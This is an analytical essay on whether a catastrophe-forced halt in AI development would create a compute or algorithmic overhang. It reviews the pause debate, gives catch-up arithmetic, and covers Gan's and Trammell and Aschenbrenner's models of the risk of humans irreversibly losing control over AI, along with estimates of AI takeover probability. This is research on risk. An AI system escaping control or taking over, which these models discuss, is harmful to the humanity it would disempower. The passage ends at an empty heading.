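# Algorithmic and hardware overhang after an involuntary pause in AI development

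## The overhang argument and how an unchosen halt changes it

Progress in artificial intelligence depends largely on compute and algorithms. Compute is the computing power available to train, run and experiment with AI models, and algorithms are the methods that turn it into capable systems. An overhang is a backlog of either. A hardware overhang is compute that built up while nobody was using it to advance AI, and that developers can use at once when work resumes. An algorithmic overhang consists of ideas for better training or use of models that built up during a halt and that nobody has yet applied at full scale. Researchers use the term effective compute for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. A developer that keeps the same chips for a year and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms doubles its effective compute.

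Overhangs come up most often in the debate over pausing AI development, where opponents of a pause argue that chips and ideas would accumulate during it and that AI capabilities would leap when it ended. They have in mind a pause that governments or companies choose. An involuntary halt is a stop or steep slowdown caused by a catastrophe, such as a war or a pandemic. The catastrophe may destroy chips and the factories that make them (fabs) during the period when the argument assumes that chips accumulate.

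Few authors have looked at this case. *Great power conflict*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the time until superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) among the things that a war between great powers would affect. According to the essay, it is unclear what technological progress and AI safety would look like after such a war, whether or not civilisation collapsed. The rest of the analysis has to start from what people have written about pauses and ask what a catastrophe changes.

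### The argument and its history

Set out in steps, the argument against pauses has five premises:

1. Developers stop training more capable models.
2. During the stop, chips keep getting better and more plentiful, and researchers keep finding better algorithms.
3. The stop ends suddenly.
4. Developers can put the backlog of chips and ideas to use at once.
5. Fast progress is more dangerous than steady progress to the same level.

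The first four premises imply that the leap will happen, and the fifth makes it a reason not to pause. Together they establish only that a pause has a drawback. Concluding that a pause does harm on balance also requires the claim that the danger of the leap outweighs the benefits of the extra time, for instance in safety research.

The term "overhang" originally had nothing to do with pauses. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk he gave with Carl Shulman about whether hardware or software would hold AI back. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need close to the largest computer that anyone can afford. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, and later growth will keep pace with hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will be far ahead by the time somebody finds the missing insight, and its owners can immediately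 run many copies, or much faster ones. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that human-level AI would arrive gradually if it came early and sharply if it came late. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, argued similarly, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), that each year without the right algorithm adds to the overhang, so the first AI may run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs.

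Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, he held that faster hardware progress would mean a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrived, and therefore a faster intelligence explosion and less opportunity to respond. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) likewise defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does.

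*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects to this original version on the grounds that an AI that showed promise would probably already be running on nearly all the hardware its developers could get, since holding back would mean forgoing profit. Developers' later behaviour bears this out. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* puts the compute deals that OpenAI secured in 2025 alone at up to $1.5 trillion. But the objection has less force against an overhang that a pause creates, because the pause forces developers to forgo that profit.

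The overhang argument shifted from delayed software to paused training in 2023. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, chief executive Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI generally smarter than humans) is better than a sudden one. Forum readers in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* disagreed about what he meant by saying that shorter timelines were likelier to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", where takeoff is the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. One took him to mean that after a ten-year delay AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Another observed that a ten-year timeline could mean that researchers work for ten years and then succeed, or that they stop for ten years and then succeed almost at once. The argument against pauses concerns the second case.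 Hadshar and Lintz write in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang".

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) gave the fullest version of the argument. Belrose pointed out that most proposals for a pause don't cover hardware research, which is politically harder to stop because the same chips are used in consumer electronics and science. Between 2006 and 2021, the price-performance of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models train, doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would improve 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. Lifting it in stages would only partly help, because the hardware developers could legally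 use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also argued for the fifth premise. Researchers make AI systems safe by watching what the systems do, correcting them and trying again, and they can use a well-tested generation of models to help with the next, slightly stronger one. A sudden leap in capability leaves little time for this work.

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) favours a brief pause in many of its scenarios once AGI is within reach, but it lists overhang among the ways pausing can backfire. He describes a "massive compute and/or algorithm overhang" and adds that the world would have lost the chance to adapt to weaker AI systems first. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern it. The distinction between compute and algorithms matters for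 an involuntary halt because a catastrophe can destroy one and leave the other intact.

### Replies from the pause debate

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, rejects the overhang argument. Soares and Yudkowsky, who want a global ban on advanced AI, doubt that keeping all the world's chips busy would make progress gradual. Intelligence may have thresholds, as the difference between chimpanzees and humans suggests, and an AI that at first needed a large share of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand faster AIs run. If training takes the most compute, finishing it also frees a large amount of hardware for running copies, which creates an overhang without any pause. They also think that growing stronger AIs as early as possible doesn't teach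 anyone how to make them care about what their designers want. They add that Altman later built far more computing hardware, which they take as proof that the argument was an excuse.

That last point concerns Altman's sincerity and does not affect the argument. The others are stronger, but they mainly suggest a smaller difference between a world with a pause and a world without one. Soares and Yudkowsky do not show that a pause would add nothing to the backlog. However, their point about the hardware freed when training ends also applies after a catastrophe, because a smaller stock of chips might still run a great many copies of an already trained model.

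A forum post from the same debate, *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, separates two claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that the overhang makes a pause harmful on balance. The second is that it makes a pause less helpful than a naive estimate would suggest. The first claim needs much more support, because it requires a side effect of the pause to be larger than the main effect. For that to happen, the rebound has to be very quick. Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence would take a couple of years without a pause. Safety researchers would then lose much working time with advanced models only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

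The author doubts that they could, for an economic reason. Hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure (tools for large training runs, teams of skilled people in one place) all respond to demand from AI developers. A pause reduces that demand, so chip investment and production fall, and fewer people enter the field. Many of the missing steps also have to happen in sequence, so they may take nearly as long after the pause as they would have without it.

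A commenter answered with an estimate of growth over three years. Three chip generations, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. A similar gain in algorithms would raise that to 4,096, and doubling spending every year would multiply it by eight, to about 32,000. The author replied that this assumes chip makers' plans don't depend on expected sales. The commenter thought that video games and the use of existing models would keep sales up. Both have a point, and another commenter usefully explained that the answer depends on the kind of pause. If it stopped all AI research, the author's reasoning would hold, but if it only capped the largest training runs, some 90% of the overhang problem would remain. They were all discussing policy, but a catastrophe severe enough to halt AI development would often be more like the full stop than the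 cap, because it would disrupt suppliers, customers and research together.

### Returning to trend or resuming from the old level

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman (2023) uses two deliberately simple models to consider how far developers would catch up after a stop. He too is writing about policy, specifically limits on training compute.

In the catch-up model, the underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers return to it when the pause ends. In the resumption model, progress resumes from the old level at the old rate, so the pause delays capabilities by exactly its own length. Let C(t) be the capability that the best AI would have had at time t without a pause, and let T be the length of the pause. After the pause, capability is C(t) in the catch-up model and C(t − T) in the resumption model. Intermediate cases can be written C(t − kT), where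 k is the share of the pause that becomes lasting delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that the effective compute of the largest training run would have grown fourfold every year without a pause, and that the pause lasts two years. When development restarts, developers face a sixteenfold step under catch-up and no step under resumption. If k is one half, they face a fourfold step and end up one year behind where they would have been without the pause.

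Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between full catch-up and simple resumption, but he does not know where. Full catch-up is unrealistic because developers learn by doing. A training run of 10^28 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute) would go better for a developer that had completed a run a tenth that size a year before. Better models also speed up further progress by helping with research, earning revenue, attracting investors and staff, and generating data, and a pause interrupts all of these. But simple resumption is also unrealistic if cheaper chips and newer methods have made a larger run possible in the meantime. As one test, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been much weaker, then accumulated chips alone add little, and ideas matter more.

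Both models assume that what existed before the pause survives it. A catastrophe can push k above one, because if developers have to spend years replacing what they lost before they can advance again, the lasting delay exceeds the length of the halt. Stein-Perlman does not discuss destroyed hardware, but two of his remarks apply to it directly. He says that rapid progress after a pause requires both a sudden end and the ability to catch up. He also thinks that overhang clearly does not arise from measures that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, and a large war would do both.

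A "jump" after a halt could therefore mean any of three outcomes. In what follows, the old frontier is the highest AI capability reached before the halt. A recovery to the old frontier restores capabilities people already had, though it may happen within weeks and look dramatic. A jump past the old frontier is an abrupt rise above it soon after work resumes, and this is what the argument against pauses predicts. A return to trend is growth fast enough to reach the level AI would have had without the halt. Developers could return to trend gradually, for example over ten years, and capabilities could also jump past the old frontier but remain well below the trend.

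### What can survive, and what can grow

Which of these outcomes is possible depends on three stocks that could outlast a catastrophe.

Ideas survive in papers, in code and in researchers' heads. Weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, survive wherever somebody keeps a copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without training it again. This can take only a small number of chips. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's essay guessed that GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 graphics processors to train and about eight to run. Compute survives as the chips already installed in data centres, provided that they still have electricity, cooling and people to maintain them. Fabs determine how quickly new chips can be added.

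Chips, algorithms and model weights that survive a halt can support a recovery to the old frontier, but a jump past it requires something to have grown during the halt. Weights do not improve unless someone trains them further, so the growth has to come from chips or algorithms, and gains in one have to outweigh losses in the other. If a catastrophe left a tenth of the world's compute, algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient to bring total effective compute back to its earlier level. The frontier could recover somewhat sooner than this suggests, because it depends on the largest single training run rather than the world total, and survivors might pool their chips for one run or let it go on for longer. Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"* makes the related point that, for forecasting, the amount of hardware a developer could use if it wanted to matters more than the global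 supply.

### Three patterns of damage

Catastrophes differ in which stocks they destroy, and three patterns cover the main possibilities. The examples are typical cases, though a pandemic could kill so many engineers that data centres fail, and a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear.

| Premise | Hardware spared (a pandemic) | Fabs lost, installed chips spared (a war over Taiwan) | Both lost (a large nuclear war) |
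|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops | Holds if staff cannot work | Doubtful: training can go on with installed chips | Holds |
| Chips and ideas keep improving | Weakened for both | Fails for chips, may hold for ideas | Fails for chips, doubtful for ideas |
| The stop ends suddenly | Possible | Unlikely: new chips arrive as fabs reopen | Fails |
| Developers can use the backlog at once | Holds for installed chips | Holds for ideas that suit the installed chips | Fails |
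| Fast progress is more dangerous | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

A pandemic comes closest to the pause that Belrose and Bostrom describe. The data centres and model weights remain intact, so developers can start large training runs quickly once staff return. The growth of the backlog is uncertain. Chip factories need workers and supplies, so Belrose's doubling every 2.5 years would probably slow down, and researchers who are ill or caring for others have fewer ideas. Chips installed before the pandemic allow only a recovery. A hardware overhang would occur only if chip deliveries continued while training stopped, or if chip design continued and production could restart at once. That could happen if governments kept fabs open as essential industry while AI developers sent their staff home.

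A war over Taiwan would have a different effect, because the island's fabs make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If the fabs were lost but data centres elsewhere survived, compute would stop growing, but developers could keep training with what they had. That would be a steep slowdown rather than a halt, which puts the argument's first premise in doubt. Much less algorithmic overhang would build up, because researchers who still had chips could apply new ideas as they found them, and progress would continue in small steps. However, Stein-Perlman notes that some algorithmic improvements become available, or become the best choice, only at larger scale. A backlog of improvements that need more compute than anyone has could grow for as long as the shortage lasted. How quickly developers could then use them would depend on how quickly new fabs delivered chips.

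After a large nuclear war, the overhang mechanism would barely operate. Training would stop, but chips would also become scarcer, and the people who might have improved the algorithms would be dead or busy surviving. Developers would lack the machines to use any backlog at once. Heninger, in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, allows for an external pause, "perhaps due to regulation or war", but only if progress in the inputs continues, which it would not after such a war. Scattered copies of ideas and weights may still survive, and they could make rebuilding AI much faster than developing it the first time. AI would then return quickly to the old frontier, possibly decades late, but it could jump past that frontier only if compute recovered faster than developers absorbed it.

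The premise that fast progress is dangerous holds in all three patterns, because it doesn't depend on what causes the progress. It may matter more after an involuntary halt. Supporters of a chosen pause expect safety researchers to use the time, and can argue that this work offsets the risk of a sudden jump. A catastrophe may stop safety research too, in which case even a modest jump would come without any extra preparation.

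## Mathematical models of catching up after a halt

Simple arithmetic shows how long better algorithms would take to make up for compute lost in a catastrophe. Estimating how fast capabilities would then rise, and whether that pace adds danger, requires a model in which AI systems speed up AI research. The most useful such model describes a pause that governments choose, so it needs some changes to fit a catastrophe.

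### How long better algorithms take to replace lost compute

Let s be the compute available when work resumes, whether from surviving or rebuilt chips, as a share of the compute available before the halt. Let g be the factor by which algorithms improve each year, and t the number of years since the halt began. Effective compute relative to the old frontier is then s × g^t, which returns to 1 after ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

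If a tenth of compute remains and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, making up the loss takes ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years. Researchers who have lost most of their computers would probably find new methods more slowly. If they work at a third of the old pace, algorithms improve by the cube root of 3, or about 1.44-fold, each year, and making up the loss takes about 6.3 years. If algorithms had been improving 10-fold a year, making up the loss would take one year at the old pace and three years at the slower one.

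| Compute left | 3-fold a year | A third of that pace | 10-fold a year | A third of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.6 years | 1.9 years | 0.3 years | 0.9 years |
| One quarter | 1.3 years | 3.8 years | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 1.0 years | 3.0 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 12.6 years | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |

The assumed pace of progress affects the catch-up time about as much as the amount of compute lost. Recovering from a 90% loss at the fastest pace takes less time than recovering from a 50% loss at the slowest. Experiments on how much algorithmic research depends on large computers can narrow the range of estimates, as can evidence on how quickly factories and data centres recover. If compute doubled every year from a tenth of its old level while algorithms improved 3-fold a year, together they would make up the loss in about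 1.3 years.

All of these times measure how long effective compute takes to return to the old frontier. A jump past it requires s × g^t to exceed 1 before anybody uses the new methods. If a three-year halt left a tenth of compute and algorithms improved 3-fold a year, they would become 27 times as efficient, and developers would restart with 2.7 times the old effective compute. If algorithms improved only 3-fold over the whole halt, developers would restart with 0.3 times the old level, and no jump would be possible.

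Even the 2.7-fold step is small compared with normal progress. If compute had been doubling every six months and algorithms improving 3-fold a year, effective compute would have been growing 12-fold a year, so a 2.7-fold step equals about five months of that growth. Returning to trend would take much longer. In the example where developers make up the loss after 2.1 years, effective compute would by then have been about 180 times higher without the catastrophe.

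The formula also assumes that a new method helps as much on a small computer as on a large one. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they cut the compute needed for a given performance by a larger factor when more compute is used. Survivors with few chips would gain less from such methods until they had rebuilt, so the times in the table are too short for them.

### A model in which compute keeps growing

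In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a lab whose own AI systems speed up its research. Gan asks what regulators can promise when they slow AI development, including by pausing it.

The model measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the lab has an AI that fully automates software engineering, and at 1 it has an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a lab at full speed would need 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

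Compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. Research speed is proportional to the square root of the lab's research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Better models also speed up research. With the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom. Over the 18 months, compute grows 8-fold, which multiplies research speed by 2.8, and the better models multiply it by another ten. The lab therefore needs about 15 months for the first half of the index and three for the second.

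The effect of a pause follows from a short calculation. Call the square root of research compute "research capacity", and set it to 1 at the start of the climb. It doubles every 12 months. Each step up the index needs a certain amount of capacity, added up over time, and the amount is the same whenever the lab takes the step. The whole climb therefore needs a fixed total. Capacity that starts at r and doubles every 12 months adds up, over T months, to an amount proportional to r × (2^(T/12) − 1). At full speed r is 1 and T is 18, so the total is 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83. The length of the climb from any other starting capacity is

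T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / r).

If the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, compute grows 4-fold in the meantime and r is 2. The climb then takes about 11.2 months instead of 18, so the lab finishes about 5.2 months late, counting the pause. The lasting delay is 0.44 of the pause, roughly midway between the full catch-up and the simple resumption that Stein-Perlman described.

In this model, what opponents of a pause call a leap is a steeper climb that lasts most of a year. Capability starts from the old frontier and at first rises twice as fast as it would have at that level without the pause, because the lab has compute from 12 months later. As the lab makes up time against its old schedule, that difference shrinks to 5.2 months, and by the end of the climb capability is rising only about 35% faster than it would have at the same level without the pause.

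The result depends on compute growing as fast during the pause as before it, which Gan lists as a limitation of the paper. Critics of the overhang argument dispute this assumption, saying that chip makers would invest less if AI developers stopped buying chips. The assumption may fail completely after a catastrophe.

### The same climb with damaged compute

Gan does not consider destroyed hardware, but the equation works for any starting capacity. The figures below are new calculations using the equation, not results from the paper. They assume the halt comes at the start of the climb and the best existing models survive, so the lab resumes from the old frontier.

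Suppose compute is at a quarter of its old level when work resumes and then doubles every six months, as before. Research capacity is the square root of a quarter, so r is one half, and the climb takes about 26.6 months. If the halt lasted 12 months, the lab finishes 20.6 months late, a lasting delay 1.7 times the length of the halt.

| Compute when work resumes, relative to before the halt | Length of the climb | Length if new ideas have tripled efficiency |
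|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Gan's 12-month pause) | 11.2 months | 7.3 months |
| The same | 18.0 months | 12.5 months |
| One quarter | 26.6 months | 19.7 months |
| One tenth | 33.1 months | 25.4 months |
| One hundredth | 51.2 months | 42.4 months |

As long as compute then grows at its old rate and no new ideas have accumulated, the climb is faster than the original only if compute on resumption exceeds its level before the halt. This threshold does not depend on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, although the length of the climb does. After a loss of three quarters of compute, a climb that originally took 18 months would take 29.1 months if speed rose in proportion to compute, and 23.4 months if it rose only with the fourth root. The threshold also does not depend on how strongly better models speed up research, because the total of 1.83 covers the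 whole climb, however the difficulty is spread along it.

The growth rate after the halt matters as much as the starting level. If compute starts at a quarter of its old level but doubles every three months, twice as fast as before, the climb takes 18.3 months, almost exactly as long as the original. If compute doubles every year instead, the climb takes 36 months, and with no growth it takes more than five years.

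A war over Taiwan might destroy fabs but spare data centres elsewhere. In the model, compute then stays at its old level, and the climb takes about 31.7 months. That is longer than if three quarters of compute disappeared but growth resumed at the old rate, so over a climb of this length, losing the fabs can cause a longer delay than losing most of the chips. The comparison is rough, because a catastrophe that destroyed three quarters of the chips would probably also slow production of new ones.

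Even with a hundredth of its old compute, a lab needs less than three times as long as before, partly because of the square root and partly because compute soon grows back. Progress also remains fast in the second half of the index, which takes the lab 2.9 months with full compute, 2.1 months after a 12-month pause with growing compute, and 3.6 months after the loss of three quarters of its compute. Most of this speed comes from AI systems that improve AI research, so people might see capabilities rise very fast during a recovery even if there was no overhang.

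### What accumulated ideas would add

During a pause in Gan's model, researchers discover nothing that would advance AI capability. The overhang argument assumes that they do make such discoveries, which one can add to the model in two ways.

The simpler approach treats new ideas as a multiplier on compute, as in the bookkeeping above. If compute is at a quarter of its old level, ideas have to raise efficiency more than 4-fold before the climb becomes faster than the original. This takes 15 months if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and 3.8 years at a third of that pace. At the faster pace, the climb would take 19.7 months after a one-year halt, still slightly longer than without any halt, and 13.8 months after a two-year halt, when ideas would have raised efficiency 9-fold. At the slower pace, the climb would take 21.9 months after a two-year halt.

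An algorithmic overhang could therefore outweigh a serious loss of hardware, but only if researchers kept finding better methods at nearly the old rate for well over a year while nobody used the remaining quarter of the world's compute to apply them.

The multiplier probably overstates what ideas found during a halt would add. Capability research in Gan's model already includes the search for better methods, so the lab would have found some of those ideas in the course of that research anyway. These ideas reduce the amount of research left to do without making every later step faster.

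Under the second way of counting, a lab with a quarter of its old compute finishes the climb in 18 months or less only if its researchers have already done half of the total research work by the time they resume. A lab running at full speed with all its compute does that half in its first 11.2 months. Researchers would have to do the same work during the halt with far fewer experiments, so an algorithmic overhang large enough to speed up the climb looks much harder to build.

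### How soon a developer that was behind could catch up

The model so far follows a single lab, but a catastrophe might hit the leading developers hardest while a competitor some months behind keeps working. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long such a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

The paper concerns a pause agreement between two countries that one of them secretly breaks. The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and by adopting what the leader has already developed. Adoption closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to make up the six-month lag.

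That time shrinks if both countries first keep to the agreement while their compute grows. A follower that breaks it after six months needs 10.25 months to reach the leader's level, compared with 8.61 months after 12 months of compliance and 5.74 after 24. The capability gap is the same in each case because neither side has advanced, but a follower that waits longer has more compute with which to close it. The result barely changes if the full climb takes 36 months instead of 18, with a catch-up time of 5.80 months after 24 months of compliance. Gan chose the six-month lag and the initial 12 months to match judgments by the AI Futures Project, so these are inputs to the model and the decline is its result.

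For a voluntary pause, this is a clear case of hardware overhang. The visible frontier does not advance, but the time needed to reach it falls by half. In a catastrophe that destroys compute, that time increases instead.

Gan also gives an equation for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, which suits a survivor whose competitor's laboratories no longer exist. With as much compute as the leader had, such a follower makes up a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Gan does not apply the equation to smaller amounts of compute for this purpose, but doing so gives 8.0 months with a quarter of the leader's compute and 11.4 months with a tenth. These are the times to reach the old frontier, and they are short because the follower was already close to it before the catastrophe. The full advance beyond that frontier would take 26.6 months with a quarter of the old compute and 33.1 months with a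 tenth.

### Whether a faster climb is more dangerous

The last premise of the overhang argument is that fast progress is more dangerous than steady progress to the same level. Gan explicitly models the danger of a pause, and the premise fails in most of the model's cases.

Gan measures the danger of irreversibly losing human control over AI as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that control has been lost. One kind, state hazard, comes from operating a model of a given capability and accrues every month. The other, step hazard, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and it accrues with each unit of capability gained, however quickly the lab gains it.

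In the main scenario, a full-speed climb has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a judgment Gan again takes from the AI Futures Project. Each kind of hazard contributes half. Gan also cites much lower forecasts. One group of forecasters puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5% to 10%.

To isolate the effect of timing, Gan assumes that safety research produces nothing. A 12-month pause at the start of the climb keeps the lab operating its existing model for another year, which adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard. Afterwards the lab passes through each later level more quickly, which reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201. Step hazard stays the same because the lab takes the same steps. Overall, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points. Catching up faster lowers the risk in this case because it shortens the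 time spent with dangerous models that nobody has learned to control.

A later pause is less favourable because the lab has a more dangerous model while it waits. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability of catastrophe. In a version where the full climb takes 36 months, a pause at the start lowers the probability by 2.30 points, and a pause raises it only if it starts after month 30.

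A catastrophe can halt AI development at any stage, so late halts matter too. However, the danger of waiting depends on the existing AI model continuing to run. A war that shut down the data centres would end the service and remove most of that danger.

Destroyed compute reverses the result for an early halt. In another new calculation with Gan's equations, compute stands at a quarter of its old level after 12 months and safety research still produces nothing. The probability of catastrophe then rises by about 4.8 percentage points, to almost 80%. There is no overhang in this case, and nearly all of the increase comes from the slower climb, during which the lab spends longer at every dangerous level.

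The assumption about safety research matters more than any of this, because whether a slow recovery is good or bad depends mainly on whether anyone makes progress on safety during it. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If safety research resumed at that rate alongside capability work, the slower climb would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 56%, because safety researchers would have more months to work. That figure is somewhat optimistic for a world with few chips, since safety research in the model depends on its share of compute and not on the amount.

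### When speed itself adds risk

Gan's favourable result for an early pause assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. A lab that advances twice as fast faces twice the hazard per month for half as many months, so the total doesn't change. Gan notes that the result could reverse if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, and calls this "the overhang worry".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) derive the condition in *Existential Risk and Growth*, using a model of technology in general. Suppose the hazard at any moment is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. Each unit of progress takes an amount of time equal to one divided by the speed, so the risk per unit of progress is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Faster progress adds risk if ζ is greater than 1, has no effect on it if ζ equals 1, and lowers it if ζ is less than 1.

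When ζ equals 1, each new technology is like a separate round of Russian roulette, no more dangerous when other rounds are played at the same time. The exponent would exceed 1 if simultaneous experiments made each other more dangerous, for instance because regulators could not keep up or developers had no time to learn from one system before building the next. Belrose's argument that safety depends on repeated trial and error is therefore an argument for an exponent above 1. Neither paper measures the exponent, and it is hard to see how anyone could before the dangerous experiments take place.

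The exponent doesn't have to be very high to change the sign of Gan's result. If the full-speed probability stays at 75%, safety research is again assumed to produce nothing, and only the response of step hazard to speed varies, the benefit of a 12-month pause at the start disappears at an exponent of about 1.6. The table gives the change in the probability of catastrophe at exponents of 1 and 2, though only the figure for 1 is Gan's.

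| Halt of 12 months at the start of the climb | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4-fold during the halt | −4.7 points | +2.7 points |
| Compute falls to a quarter | +4.8 points | +1.7 points |

With an exponent of 2, the pause that leaves more compute is riskier, as opponents of a pause would expect. After a loss of compute, a higher exponent makes the halt less harmful because the slower climb reduces step hazard. The halt still adds some risk, because the longer exposure to dangerous models adds more risk than the slower climb removes. Someone who thinks speed is the main danger therefore has less reason to worry about a halt that destroys hardware than about a voluntary pause of the same length.

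Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model how a society can respond to danger. A planner gives up some consumption to buy safety, and gives up more when faster progress raises the hazard. Once these sacrifices have begun, a brief acceleration adds risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the sacrifices reduce the hazard and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the values used in their simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1.

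They warn that this depends on nearly ideal policy and on safety measures that cost no more for many experiments than for one. Both are doubtful after a catastrophe. The model also implies that poorer societies spend less on safety, so survivors who urgently need food and housing would probably respond less than the formula suggests.

In their revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. However, they still hold that faster growth raises the risk from new technology if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that it rises more than proportionally with that rate (quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

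In the earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a large negative shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The danger per year might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century again. Their general result that faster progress does not raise this kind of risk assumes that technology passes each level only once, and a severe catastrophe breaks that assumption. By the same reasoning, a halt in AI development that also destroyed trained models and the knowledge of how to build them would expose survivors to the risks of earlier AI systems a second time.

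## Experiments on whether algorithms advance when computing power is scarce

The calculations so far assumed a rate of algorithmic progress, which determines how soon better algorithms could make up for lost compute. A catastrophe could lower that rate, because researchers with few chips might find fewer good ideas, and the ideas they did find might bring little benefit on the chips that survived. Nobody has run an experiment on either possibility with a catastrophe in mind. The closest evidence comes from studies of compute caps, of past progress in language models, and of modern programs running on old computers.

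### How much compute new ideas have needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how much algorithmic progress governments could prevent by capping the compute of each researcher or developer. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, two of the best openly available models of 2024. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Nine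 of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so a few short runs are enough to test them.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Both caps are tiny by current standards. Half of the innovations took fewer than 10^21 operations, which eight H100s running at a third of their top speed perform in a little over four days. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

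Fewer of the innovations would have been possible under both limits than under either alone. According to the figures in Barnett's catalogue, only about a third took fewer than 10^21 operations and also ran on the equivalent of eight H100s or less. Several methods that need little total computation have to run on dozens or hundreds of chips at once.

The main weakness of the count is that it treats every innovation as equally important, so a change that saves a few percent of compute counts as much as the transformer. The transformer would have fit under the caps, but the Chinchilla scaling laws would not, because developing them took about 10^23 operations. Those laws showed developers how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Barnett suggests weighting innovations by how much compute they save, but leaves this to later work.

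The innovations that fit under the caps are also mostly old. Fourteen of the 36 date from 2023 or 2024, and only three of those took fewer than 10^21 operations. All three are methods for spreading a training run across many chips, which would be least useful to a developer that had just lost most of its chips. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. The largest training runs of 2025 used 10 to 100 times more than that, so a leading developer that lost 90% to 99% of its compute that year would have had about 10^24 operations left for a training run.

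However, researchers tend to use the compute they have, so the growth doesn't prove that new ideas require more of it. Barnett expects researchers with less compute to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier. They might also turn to innovations that suit small systems. His estimates leave out failed experiments, so researchers used more compute than he counted, though they might have needed less if they had been more careful.

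A cap limits each group separately and leaves thousands of groups trying different ideas, whereas a catastrophe reduces the total number of experiments and may also reduce the number of people who can run them. The catalogue is good evidence that a few surviving servers would be enough to test many kinds of ideas, but it does not show how often the survivors would find one that worked.

Researchers with few chips would also have trouble confirming what they found. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Years of research on a few chips would therefore leave a long list of candidates, and developers would need time and compute on larger machines to find out which ones work at scale. This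 makes an algorithmic overhang slower to use than the overhang argument assumes.

### Ideas whose value grows with compute

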